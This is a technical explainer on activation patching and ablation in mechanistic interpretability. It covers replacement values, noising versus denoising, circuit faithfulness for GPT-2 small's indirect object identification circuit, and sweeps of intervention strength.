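# Testing Whether Activation Patching and Ablation Results Hold Across Intervention Strengths and Prompts

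## What a patching or ablation result says

In activation patching and ablation experiments, a researcher runs a trained neural network on a prompt (the text it has to continue), overwrites part of its internal state with another value, and records how the output changes. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, gets much of its causal evidence from these experiments. Each experiment uses a particular replacement value, size of change and set of prompts, and a result that is accurate for those choices can fail for others. Some results carried over to other choices and some did not in the field's best-studied case, where a small language model completes a sentence with the right person's name.

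### The model and the task

The model is GPT-2 small, a transformer with about 124 million parameters. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP layer, a small network that works on each position separately. Heads and MLP layers read from the stream and add their output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next.

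GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Researchers label a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. An activation is the vector that a part of the network produces on a given input. A component is any part a researcher can intervene on: a head, an MLP layer, or a connection between two of them. Because components add to a common sum, a researcher can easily swap one contribution and let the rest of the computation run. Later components then take the altered sum as input, so the change in the model's output includes the effects of changes in their activations.

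The task, called indirect object identification, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary", the indirect object, meaning the person who receives something. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and items.

They scored the model by its logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. At a logit difference of 3.56, the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that only signals that some name comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*,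 prefer the measure for this reason and because the contributions of different components to it add up almost linearly. However, a patch that damages the model can lower the wrong name's logit and so look like an improvement, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

### Patching and recovery

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

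1. The clean run processes the original sentence and stores the activations.
2. The corrupted run processes a sentence with a crucial difference. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer is now "John".
3. The patched run processes the corrupted sentence again, but with the activation of one chosen component copied in from the clean run. The clean sentence is then the donor prompt.

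Recovery is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean outputs that the patch restores. In a made-up example, the output is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", which is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. The patch restores 3.0 of the 4.0-point gap, so recovery is 75%.

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75

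A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. Values below 0 and above 1 can also occur.

Recovery reflects only what differs between the two sentences. A component that helps the model parse English produces much the same activation on both, so patching it has little effect, even if the model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the Mary and John sentence and what patching traces in each case. Replacing the second "John" with an unrelated name such as "Alice" removes the repetition, so patching finds the components that respond to it. Changing the second "John" to "Mary", as in the corrupted run above, alters both the indirect object and its position in the sentence, so patching traces the two together.

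The direction of patching also affects what the result shows. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for it. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. If both heads are necessary, restoring one doesn't bring the answer back, but corrupting one removes it.

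### Ablation and steering

Ablation replaces an activation with a value meant to remove its information, such as zero, an average over many prompts, or the activation from an unrelated prompt. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three different names. This average erases which name a head was carrying and whether any name was repeated, but keeps what all the sentences share.

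Steering adds to an activation where patching and ablation overwrite it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) writes the operation as

h ← h + αv

where h is the residual stream at some layer and position, v is a chosen direction and α is the strength. A common way to get v is to subtract the average activation on one group of examples from the average on a contrasting group. The same v and α can be reused on any prompt, but, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the effect on the output depends on the state to which the vector is added and on what later layers do with the sum.

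### The published circuit

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers think is responsible for a behaviour. For the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. They summed up its computation as an algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

Two of the classes recur throughout the literature on this circuit. The Name Mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) act at the last position of the sentence. They attend to earlier names, meaning they draw information from those positions, and copy the name they attend to into the output. The S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) make the Name Movers attend less to the repeated name, "John" (the S stands for the subject of the sentence). Patching all four S-Inhibition heads, so that the Name Movers received those heads'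 output from a sentence with unrelated names, made the Name Movers attend less to "Mary" and more to "John". Earlier heads detect the repetition. Negative Name Movers make the correct answer less likely, and Backup Name Movers take over the copying only when the regular Name Movers are missing.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentences while ablating every head outside the circuit. The average logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of it. This is the circuit's faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write it as a percentage:

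faithfulness = (logit difference of the circuit / logit difference of the full model) × 100

Faithfulness and recovery are easy to confuse because both rescale the logit difference so that 1, or 100%, means full performance. A recovery of 0 means the logit difference matches the corrupted run's, while a faithfulness of 0, in this form, means the model has no preference between the names, and the corrupted run isn't used. With the constructed numbers above, a circuit that scores 2.0 against the full model's 3.0 is 67% faithful, while a patch that reaches 2.0 has a recovery of 0.75.

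The experiments also test different things. One puts a few clean activations into a corrupted run, and the other removes everything else from a clean run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured recovery on this task for sets of 3 to 13 heads, clipping values to the range from 0 to 1. Recovery averaged 0.964 for the three Name Movers alone and 0.972 for the 13 heads. A Name Mover's activation from the clean run already includes the effects of earlier heads on that sentence, so restoring it also restores those effects. The small difference in recovery therefore doesn't show that the other heads hardly matter.

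### What the number is an average of

Asiaee gives a general form for results like these. Let X be the prompt, or the pair of clean and corrupted prompts. Let I be the intervention, including which components it touches, what it puts there and how far it moves them. Let Y(X, I) be the score of a single run, for example its recovery. The reported effect is an estimate of

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

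Here E stands for the average, D is the prompt distribution and Π (capital pi) is the intervention distribution, the rule by which the experimenter picks interventions. If every run uses the same intervention, Π contains just that one. For the circuit of Wang and colleagues, D is the output of their sentence generator and Π is a single intervention, mean ablation of everything outside the circuit. (Strictly, the 87% is one such average divided by another. Miller and colleagues found that taking the percentage for each sentence first, and averaging afterwards, gives substantially higher figures.)

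More prompts from D make the estimate of θ more precise, but a different D or Π defines a different θ, which need not be close to the first. Asiaee's experiment on a small network that classifies handwritten digits illustrates this. Asiaee cut one hidden layer from 512 units to 256, then swapped activations between pairs of images in both the original and the reduced network, swapping each unit with probability p, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. For one method of choosing which units to keep, the networks agreed in 99.0% of trials at p = 0.1 and in 68.9% at p = 0.5. These figures measure agreement under mild and severe disturbance, so a report that gives the average agreement without p is incomplete.

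The same holds on the language task. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads, keeping to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median faithfulness was well above 100%. Faithfulness was also consistently higher for sentences that mention the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") than for those that mention the receiver first, so the overall figure depends on the mix of the two orders. Suppose a circuit is 95% faithful on one order and 75% on the other. An even mix averages 85%, and a mix with nine times as many sentences of the first order averages 93%, even though the model, the circuit and the ablation method are the same.

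### Why two results may disagree

If one test of a circuit gives 87% and another gives 70%, the gap may be sampling noise. Each test used a finite number of sentences, so another draw from the same generator would have given somewhat different figures. A confidence interval shows how different. Larger samples shrink a gap caused by sampling noise.

The true effect may also differ between the two conditions, in which case larger samples only make the gap clearer. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give one reason to expect this. They show that the effect measured by patching a component includes interaction terms, which measure how much that effect depends on the states of other components. A new prompt changes those states, so it can change the effect too. They propose using the size and sign of the interactions to flag conclusions that depend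 on the prompts. In the circuit for the Mary and John task, they found that interactions caused patching to miss some components and overstate the importance of others.

Wang and colleagues had already tested prompts with an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift. Both names then occur twice, so repetition no longer identifies the wrong one. On these prompts the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. Adding a sentence about John instead slightly improved performance, so the added length did not cause the drop. The drop fits the proposed algorithm, which relies on detecting a repeated name. But the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that is absent from the original sentences and that the published analysis does not cover.

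The remaining possibility is that the explanation is wrong, which may not show in the numbers. In the 2022 study, a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation, though it omits heads that the model uses. Removing all the Name Movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backups compensated. The circuit can also diverge from the full model under further intervention. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the two differently, and found sets that produced a gap of as much as 3.09.

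Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position*, "Validation is not identification." A high score shows what happened under an intervention, but inferring a mechanism from it requires further assumptions. For patching, they list three: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway, and the metric reflects the property of interest. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating such assumptions. They chose the papers by hand, so the result does not estimate how common this omission is in the field, but the ten included the 2022 circuit paper.

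A real difference between conditions counts against the explanation only if the explanation was meant to cover those conditions. For example, a failure on other sentences does not contradict the claim that "these heads produce the answer on sentences from these 15 templates," but it may contradict the claim that "these heads are how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects."

### Using a result somewhere else

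People usually study mechanisms to predict how a model will act on new inputs, or to remove or monitor a behaviour. These uses take a θ measured under one D and Π and apply it under another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If changing an activation makes a chat model refuse harmful requests more often, the experiment supports the claim that this intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the intervention will hold up against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the refusal), but a developer who installs it as a safeguard needs it to. They cite model edits that reverted when someone paraphrased the prompt, and steering vectors that were badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged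 that about half could be read as asserting more than the method had established. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

Suppose that patching one head in a circuit moves the logit difference by 0.5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether the head would still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head. Anyone who reuses the number in an account of the circuit assumes that it would. Patching one component at a time generally cannot test this assumption, because two mechanisms can give the same result for every such patch but different results when both heads change. The paper's test changed both an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover in GPT-2 small. The effect of a fixed change to the Name Mover's output stayed nearly the same when the S-Inhibition head changed, shifting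 by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A replication on 24 new prompts met the size criteria they had set in advance. They still call the finding exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

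## Choosing what replaces the activation

Wang and colleagues measured the Mary and John circuit's 87% faithfulness by replacing the activations of heads outside the circuit with their averages over sentences with three different names. They could instead have used zeros, activations from a single other sentence, noise, or a constant fitted to do as little damage as possible. These values remove different information and move the activation by different amounts, so each gives a different intervention distribution Π and possibly a different faithfulness score.

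### What each value removes

Zero ablation replaces the activation with a vector of zeros. This removes both what the component computed about the prompt and anything it adds on every prompt, such as a constant push towards predicting names. Zero is an arbitrary choice of value. Later layers were trained with the constant part present, so removing it can disrupt them even if they don't depend on the prompt-specific information.

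Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that all its prompts share. For example, the average that Wang and colleagues used keeps the grammar, while an average over general web text would blur it. Researchers also use the term "mean ablation" for procedures that treat token positions differently. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) take a separate average at each position, which keeps information about position. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) search for the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small and pool all positions into one average, which blurs information about position.

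Resampling replaces the activation with one from another prompt. This donor prompt may be chosen at random from the same distribution, or written to differ from the original in one respect, such as the giver's name. Information that the two prompts share stays in place, but where they differ, the model loses the right information and gets the donor's wrong information instead. Miller and colleagues found this effect in Pythia-2.8B, a language model that had to complete sentences with the sport an athlete plays, out of three sports. Mean-ablating the whole model left an accuracy of about 33%, the same as random guessing. Resampling the whole model from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because the donor's sport now determined the answer.

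Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, at the start of the network. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe how Meng and colleagues did this in a 2022 study of factual recall. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", they added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower". The noise in each coordinate had three times the standard deviation found across ordinary tokens. They then restored clean activations in one part of the network at a time, to see which parts brought back the answer "Paris". The method needs no second prompt, but because the noise is added to the original embedding, some information about the subject can survive. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the noise level matters a great deal, citing Zhang and Nanda's finding that, with slightly less noise than in the 2022 study, the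 model could recover the correct completion.

### The loss-minimising constant

Li and Janson propose replacing the activation with the constant that does the least damage on the task:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(X; a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the full model's output on prompt X, M(X; a) is the output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. There is no formula for a*, so it is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean. This method, called optimal ablation, uses the same constant for every prompt, so it removes all the component's information about the particular prompt but can keep a constant part that later layers rely on.

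Their argument for the optimal constant distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information the model needs. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or conflicts with what other components carry. Zero, the mean, a random prompt's activation and the optimal constant don't depend on the prompt under test, so all four delete everything the component had computed about it. Any difference in the damage they do must therefore come from spoofing. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage than the best constant, because a random replacement's expected damage is the average over its possible values, which can't be lower than the damage from the best of those values.

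The difference is large on the Mary and John task. For the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as a random prompt's activation, and 33.0% as much as the mean. Li and Janson also ranked the components by damage under each method and compared these rankings with one from paired prompts, where the replacement activation came from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for the optimal constant, about 0.83 for the mean and for random prompts, and 0.590 for zero. Zero ablation therefore changes which components look important, as well as how important they look.

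The choice matters for factual recall too. In GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and replacing them with an optimal constant lowered it to 8.7%. Li and Janson then restored attention layers at the last token, five neighbouring layers at a time. With the constant, the best group recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average. With noise, the same figures were 20.2% and 7.0%, so the effect looked weaker and spread across more layers. They fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, a precaution that fixed values such as zero don't require.

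The optimal constant is not necessarily the correct value. Li and Janson report that, under the other ablation methods, automatic search finds circuits no larger than the published Mary and John circuit with 84–85% less damage, while under optimal ablation the improvement is only 29%. They take this as a sign that the other methods exaggerate damage, since careful manual work should have found the important components. That inference is weaker if the published circuit missed some of them. A fitted constant can also supply part of the answer. If every prompt in the set ended in "Mary", a constant that raised the logit of "Mary" would hide the loss of a head required for other names.

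### How far each value moves the activation

Simple algebra gives the average size of each move. Let a be a component's activation at some token position, μ its average over the test prompts, and V the average squared distance between a and μ. Replacing a with a constant c moves it by an average squared distance of

E‖a − c‖² = V + ‖μ − c‖²

The mean is therefore the constant that moves the activation least. An activation from an unrelated prompt has its own deviation from μ, so the distance doubles to 2V. If paired prompts come from populations with the same μ and V, the distance is 2V − 2C, where C measures how closely the two activations vary together. The table also uses a made-up example with V = 4 and ‖μ‖² = 9.

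| Replacement | Average squared distance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the test distribution | V | 4 |
| Zero | V + ‖μ‖² | 13 |
| Unrelated prompt | 2V | 8 |
| Paired prompt | 2V − 2C | 2, if C = 3 |
| Optimal constant | V + ‖μ − a*‖² | at least 4 |

Zero ablation moves this activation furthest because its average is far from zero. If ‖μ‖² were 1, zero ablation would move it by 5 and patching from an unrelated prompt would move it by 8. Adding noise to the embeddings with the recipe above changes them by 9V, where V is now the variance of the embeddings, but the change in later layers depends on how those layers process the noise.

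The damage from replacing an activation depends on the direction in which the activation moves as well as how far it moves. The optimal constant moves an activation at least as far as the mean does, but for the median component it did only a third as much damage.

### Noising and denoising

Patching can go in two directions, depending on which run receives the replacement activations. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test necessity. Zero and mean ablation of a clean run are also forms of noising. Denoising tests sufficiency by putting clean activations into a corrupted run. Meng and colleagues use denoising, but they corrupt the run with noise instead of using a corrupted prompt.

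Noising and denoising can give different results even in a simple circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising any one part of the circuit (either word's embedding, the head or the neuron) breaks the completion, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising one part at a time finds only the neuron. Restoring the head, for example, doesn't help because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps.

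The same toy model shows why a sufficient set can be smaller than the circuit. To restore the answer in a corrupted run, a researcher needs to repair only two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. To preserve the answer in a clean run while corrupting everything else, the researcher must also keep the connection from the head to the neuron clean. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the restored set as a cross-section of the circuit. The three Name Movers that Asiaee restored are also such a cross-section.

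Noising has the opposite weakness, since it can miss components that have backups, as the Name Movers do. An experimenter who doesn't know the structure in advance has reason to run both.

### Six choices in a test of a circuit

Miller and colleagues list six choices that together define an ablation test:

1. Granularity is how finely the researcher divides the model, for example into layers, heads, single neurons or learned features.
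2. The component type may be a node, an edge or a branch. Ablating a node, such as a head, changes what every later component receives from it. Ablating an edge changes what one particular later component receives. A branch is a complete path from input to output, and the number of these grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical.
3. The value is zero, a mean, another prompt's activation or noise.
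4. The token positions are either all positions or only those that the hypothesis names.
5. The direction is noising or denoising.
6. The set is either the circuit itself or its complement, meaning everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies on these choices, and no two had used the same combination. Direction and set together determine what a good circuit should do:

| Starting run | What the researcher overwrites | Expected result for a good circuit |
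|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted activations | The behaviour breaks |
| Clean | The complement, with corrupted activations | The behaviour continues |
| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean activations | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | The complement, with clean activations | The behaviour stays absent |

Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness either by corrupting everything outside it in a clean run or by restoring the circuit in a corrupted run. Restoring is the looser test of the circuit's connections, because the restored heads' clean output can also travel along connections outside the circuit. Corrupting every connection outside the circuit blocks those routes.

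### The Mary and John circuit under other methods

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with several of the six choices changed. Some alternatives scored above 100%, meaning the ablated model prefers the correct name more strongly than the full model does, and some scored below 0%, meaning it prefers the wrong name. Only the test closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated connections at the specified positions, had a median well over 100%. Ablating at every token position consistently lowered the score.

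Resampling from the sentences with three different names gave lower scores than averaging over them. The difference was statistically significant for heads (p = 0.00001) but not for connections. Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of sentences in the average. Wang and colleagues had averaged over about seven sentences per template.

The algebra above suggests how the two findings may be connected. Replacing an activation with an average over n independent prompts from the test distribution moves it by V(1 + 1/n) in average squared distance. The 1/n term arises because the average still carries some of those prompts' particular content. Resampling is the case n = 1, at 2V, and the distance falls to 1.14V at n = 7 and 1.01V at n = 100. Resampling and mean ablation are then two ends of one scale, with a small reference set between them. Using prompts from a different distribution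 adds a fixed amount for the distance between the two distributions' averages, but there is still a term that shrinks as n grows. Miller and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it may not account for the whole difference, since distance doesn't determine damage.

They conclude that if Wang and colleagues had used a different method, they might have trusted their circuit less, or included different connections and so arrived at a different algorithm. The scores also vary widely between prompts, so a difference between two methods' averages is easier to trust when both averages are computed on the same prompts.

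### A compiled transformer with a known answer

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 small, so a disagreement between two methods doesn't show which is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The model runs that program exactly, and researchers can read the correct circuit from the code.

One of these programs outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5. The compiled model has two layers, but only the first MLP layer and one attention head in the second layer contribute to the output. The disputed connection runs directly from the input to that head. The head uses only the encoding of each token's position from this connection, and that encoding is the same for every input.

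Resampling replaces the activation carried by this connection with the one from another input. The characters may differ, but the head doesn't use them, and the positions are identical. The output therefore doesn't change, and the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the positional encoding, so the head fails and the connection does count as part of the circuit. The result of mean ablation can depend on how the mean is computed. A mean taken separately at each position would agree with resampling, while a mean pooled over positions would mix the encodings from different positions and could break the head.

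This had already distorted a comparison of automatic methods for finding circuits. Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested three search algorithms on such models and treated the circuit needed under zero ablation as the correct one. The algorithms used or approximated resampling, and they appeared to miss connections. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, as the third already did. When they scored all three against the circuit needed under resampling, each recovered it perfectly.

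Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't by itself define a best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. The compiled model supports this for information that is constant across prompts. Zero ablation and resampling give different circuits for the same program, and both circuits are correct. Only the zero-ablation circuit includes working out where each token is, because resampling leaves the position information intact.

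The example is weaker evidence about their other results. The Mary and John circuit scored differently under resampling and mean ablation, even though both keep what is constant across sentences with three different names. The number of sentences in the average doesn't change the intended task either. Spoofing, or an imprecise mean, is a more natural explanation for those gaps than a change of task. In a trained network, zero ablation also mixes the two causes, since it removes constant information and gives later layers an unusual input.

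For GPT-2 small, they recommend zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to study only which name it outputs. The output measure also has to suit the mechanism being studied. The logit difference cancels out a general increase in the logits of names, so zero ablation can miss the first mechanism unless the researcher also measures the probability that the model outputs a name.

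### Findings that survive a change of value

Later work suggests that some conclusions depend much less on the replacement value than faithfulness scores do. Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including a version of the Mary and John task, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They estimated patching effects from gradients using two fast methods, EAP-IG and RelP. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and MLP layers, and another from single MLP neurons. A task's circuit included the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.

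They then overwrote each circuit and measured accuracy. Necessity is the accuracy lost from overwriting the circuit minus the accuracy lost from overwriting a random set of the same size and composition, divided by the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the loss from overwriting the task's own circuit minus the average loss from overwriting the other five tasks' circuits. They used zero ablation in their main tests, then repeated the tests with means over corrupted prompts.

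| Circuits | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero (points) | Specificity gap, mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Both main findings held under zero and mean ablation. Overwriting a task's circuit of heads and MLP layers lowers accuracy on that task, but overwriting another task's circuit lowers it nearly as much. Circuits of neurons are much more specific to their task. The accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers, 0.86 for neuron circuits found with EAP-IG, and 0.80 for those found with RelP. The largest differences under mean ablation were in the RelP neuron circuits of two Llama models, where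 necessity fell from 0.48 to 0.39 and from 0.49 to 0.36, and in the addition task, where the specificity gap grew in three models.

The design probably helps, because both measures subtract the effect of the same kind of ablation on other components, which partly cancels general damage from an unsuitable replacement value. The tests overwrote circuits but never their complements, so they check only one row of the table of four tests above. Li and Subramani did not run resampling.

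Gong and colleagues report a similar pattern on the Mary and John task. They ranked heads by how much their ablation effect grows once the three Name Movers are removed, then scored the ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is guessing. The score was between 0.941 and 0.974 for zero, mean, resampled and Gaussian replacements (the Gaussian noise matched the mean and spread of each head's own activations). Ranking heads by their effect in the intact model scored lower, from 0.603 with zero to 0.753 with the mean. Measuring the growth in each head's effect therefore mattered more than the choice of replacement value. For the random replacements, they drew one value per head and used it both before and after removing the Name Movers, so that a difference between draws couldn't be mistaken for a change in the head's role.

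Small differences are less likely to hold when the replacement changes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits for copying common and rare tokens in five Pythia models. They tested whether connections found only with tokens of one frequency help most on tokens of that frequency. Under resampling, the advantage was 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy and statistically significant in every model. Under mean ablation it was significant in none, and under zero ablation it was at most 0.012. They attribute the advantage to resampling, but their figures leave this uncertain. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was 0.048 to 0.069, which is larger than under resampling but too variable to reach significance. Under zero ablation, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance, leaving little room for a difference.

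A circuit selected with one replacement value can also fail completely with another. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), every connection outside the circuit carries activations from the corrupted prompt. With mean ablation, the circuits for completing a docstring (the description of a function in Python code) scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but the one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation in the tests by Miller and colleagues, so neither value always gives higher scores.

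### Matching the value to the claim

For a claim about what distinguishes two prompts, such as "head 9.9 carries the receiver's name", a suitable replacement activation comes from a paired prompt that changes only the distinguishing feature, here the receiver's name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this kind of patching over ablation in most situations. They advise making narrow changes when exploring, then confirming a hypothesis on a wide set of prompts that varies everything in it. Noising is suited to claims that a component is necessary, and denoising is suited to claims that it is sufficient.

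Mean ablation is the best fit for a claim that a circuit performs a task within a fixed sentence format. It replaces each activation outside the circuit with its mean at that position over prompts in the same format. The set of prompts used for the mean should be large enough that adding more no longer changes the score. Zero ablation directly tests whether the model depends on a component at all, including the part of its output that is the same for every prompt. Replacing the output with the optimal constant gives the most cautious estimate of how much the model depends on what the component computes about each prompt. Adding noise to the embeddings is a fallback for tasks with no good paired prompt, and the noise level should be reported with the result.

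One value is enough when the claim names it, as in "mean-ablating these heads lowers the logit difference by 2". A second is worth running when the claim names no value ("these heads are necessary"), when the same value both selected the circuit and tested it, or when the conclusion depends on a small difference. The second value should be one whose disagreement with the first would be informative:

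- If zero ablation does harm and a mean at each position doesn't, the component may supply something constant, or the zeros may be disrupting later layers.
- If resampling does harm and the mean doesn't, the donor's information is the likely cause.
- If the mean does harm and the optimal constant doesn't, the model can do without the component's information about the prompt, and the mean itself is misleading.

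A high score under zero ablation can also need further checking. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) adapts Llama models to languages with little training data. When all other heads were replaced with zeros, a comparison set of heads kept more accuracy than the proposed circuit on several languages. But removing the comparison set did much less harm than removing the circuit. The comparison set's high score may therefore reflect redundancy, or the removal of heads that interfere with the task. Removing the heads under test, instead of the heads outside them, exposed this problem, which changing only the replacement value might not have done.

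If two replacement values give the same ranking of the most important components but different effect sizes, the evidence supports only the ranking. If only one of them produces an effect, any claim about that effect has to include the replacement value used.

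## Sweeping the strength of the intervention

A full patch replaces an activation with its donor value. A researcher can also move the activation partway to the donor value, or past it, and measure the output at each strength. This strength sweep gives a curve of effect against strength, and the usual patching result is one point on it. The rest of the curve matters for using the result at another strength, comparing it with a result from a different method, or estimating it from gradients, which describe only very small changes.

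### Ways to vary strength

In patching, the simplest way is to interpolate:

a(α) = a₀ + α(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the component's own activation in the run and a₁ is the donor's. Setting α = 0 changes nothing, α = 1 gives the ordinary patch, and larger values move the activation past the donor's. Setting a₁ to zero or a mean gives ablation, so zero ablation at α = 0.5 halves the activation.

In steering, the researcher varies the multiplier α in h + αv, and negative values push the behaviour the other way. With noise, the researcher varies the standard deviation of the noise added to each coordinate. The researcher can also give only some coordinates the donor's value, choosing each with probability p, as Asiaee did in the digit classifier.

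### Putting strengths on one scale

These settings have different units, but they can be compared by how far each method moves an activation. The table gives the typical distance for each method. This distance can be compared with the distance between the run's own activation and the donor's, ‖a₁ − a₀‖, which is how far the activation moves when the prompt changes, or with the length (norm) of the run's own activation, ‖a₀‖. In the table's made-up example, the activation has 768 coordinates and a length of 50, and the donor's activation is 20 away.

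| Intervention | Typical distance moved | Setting that moves the example by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | α‖a₁ − a₀‖ | α = 1 |
| Steering, with v of length 4 | α‖v‖ | α = 5 |
| Noise of standard deviation s in each of d coordinates | s√d | s = 0.72 |
| Swapping coordinates with probability p | √p ‖a₁ − a₀‖ | p = 1 |
| Rotation by an angle θ at constant length | 2 sin(θ/2) ‖a₀‖ | θ = 23° |

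Every setting in the last column moves the activation by one natural difference, or 40% of the activation's length. The natural difference is a suitable unit for claims about what distinguishes two prompts, while a fraction of the activation's length is suitable for steering without a donor prompt and for comparing layers or models whose activations differ in size.

Without a conversion to the activation's usual scale, the same setting can mean very different strengths. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) added a vector of length 1 to the residual stream of Pythia models at eight stages of training. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the stream's typical component along that vector's direction grew from 0.038 at the first stage to 2.16 at the last. The added vector was therefore about 26 times the usual component at the first stage and less than half of it at the last.

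Two interventions of equal length can differ in how unusual they are along v. If the clean and donor activations in the example differ by 5 along v, a push of 20 is four times the natural difference. For steering, it is therefore useful to report the push both as a fraction of the activation's length and as a multiple of the natural difference along v.

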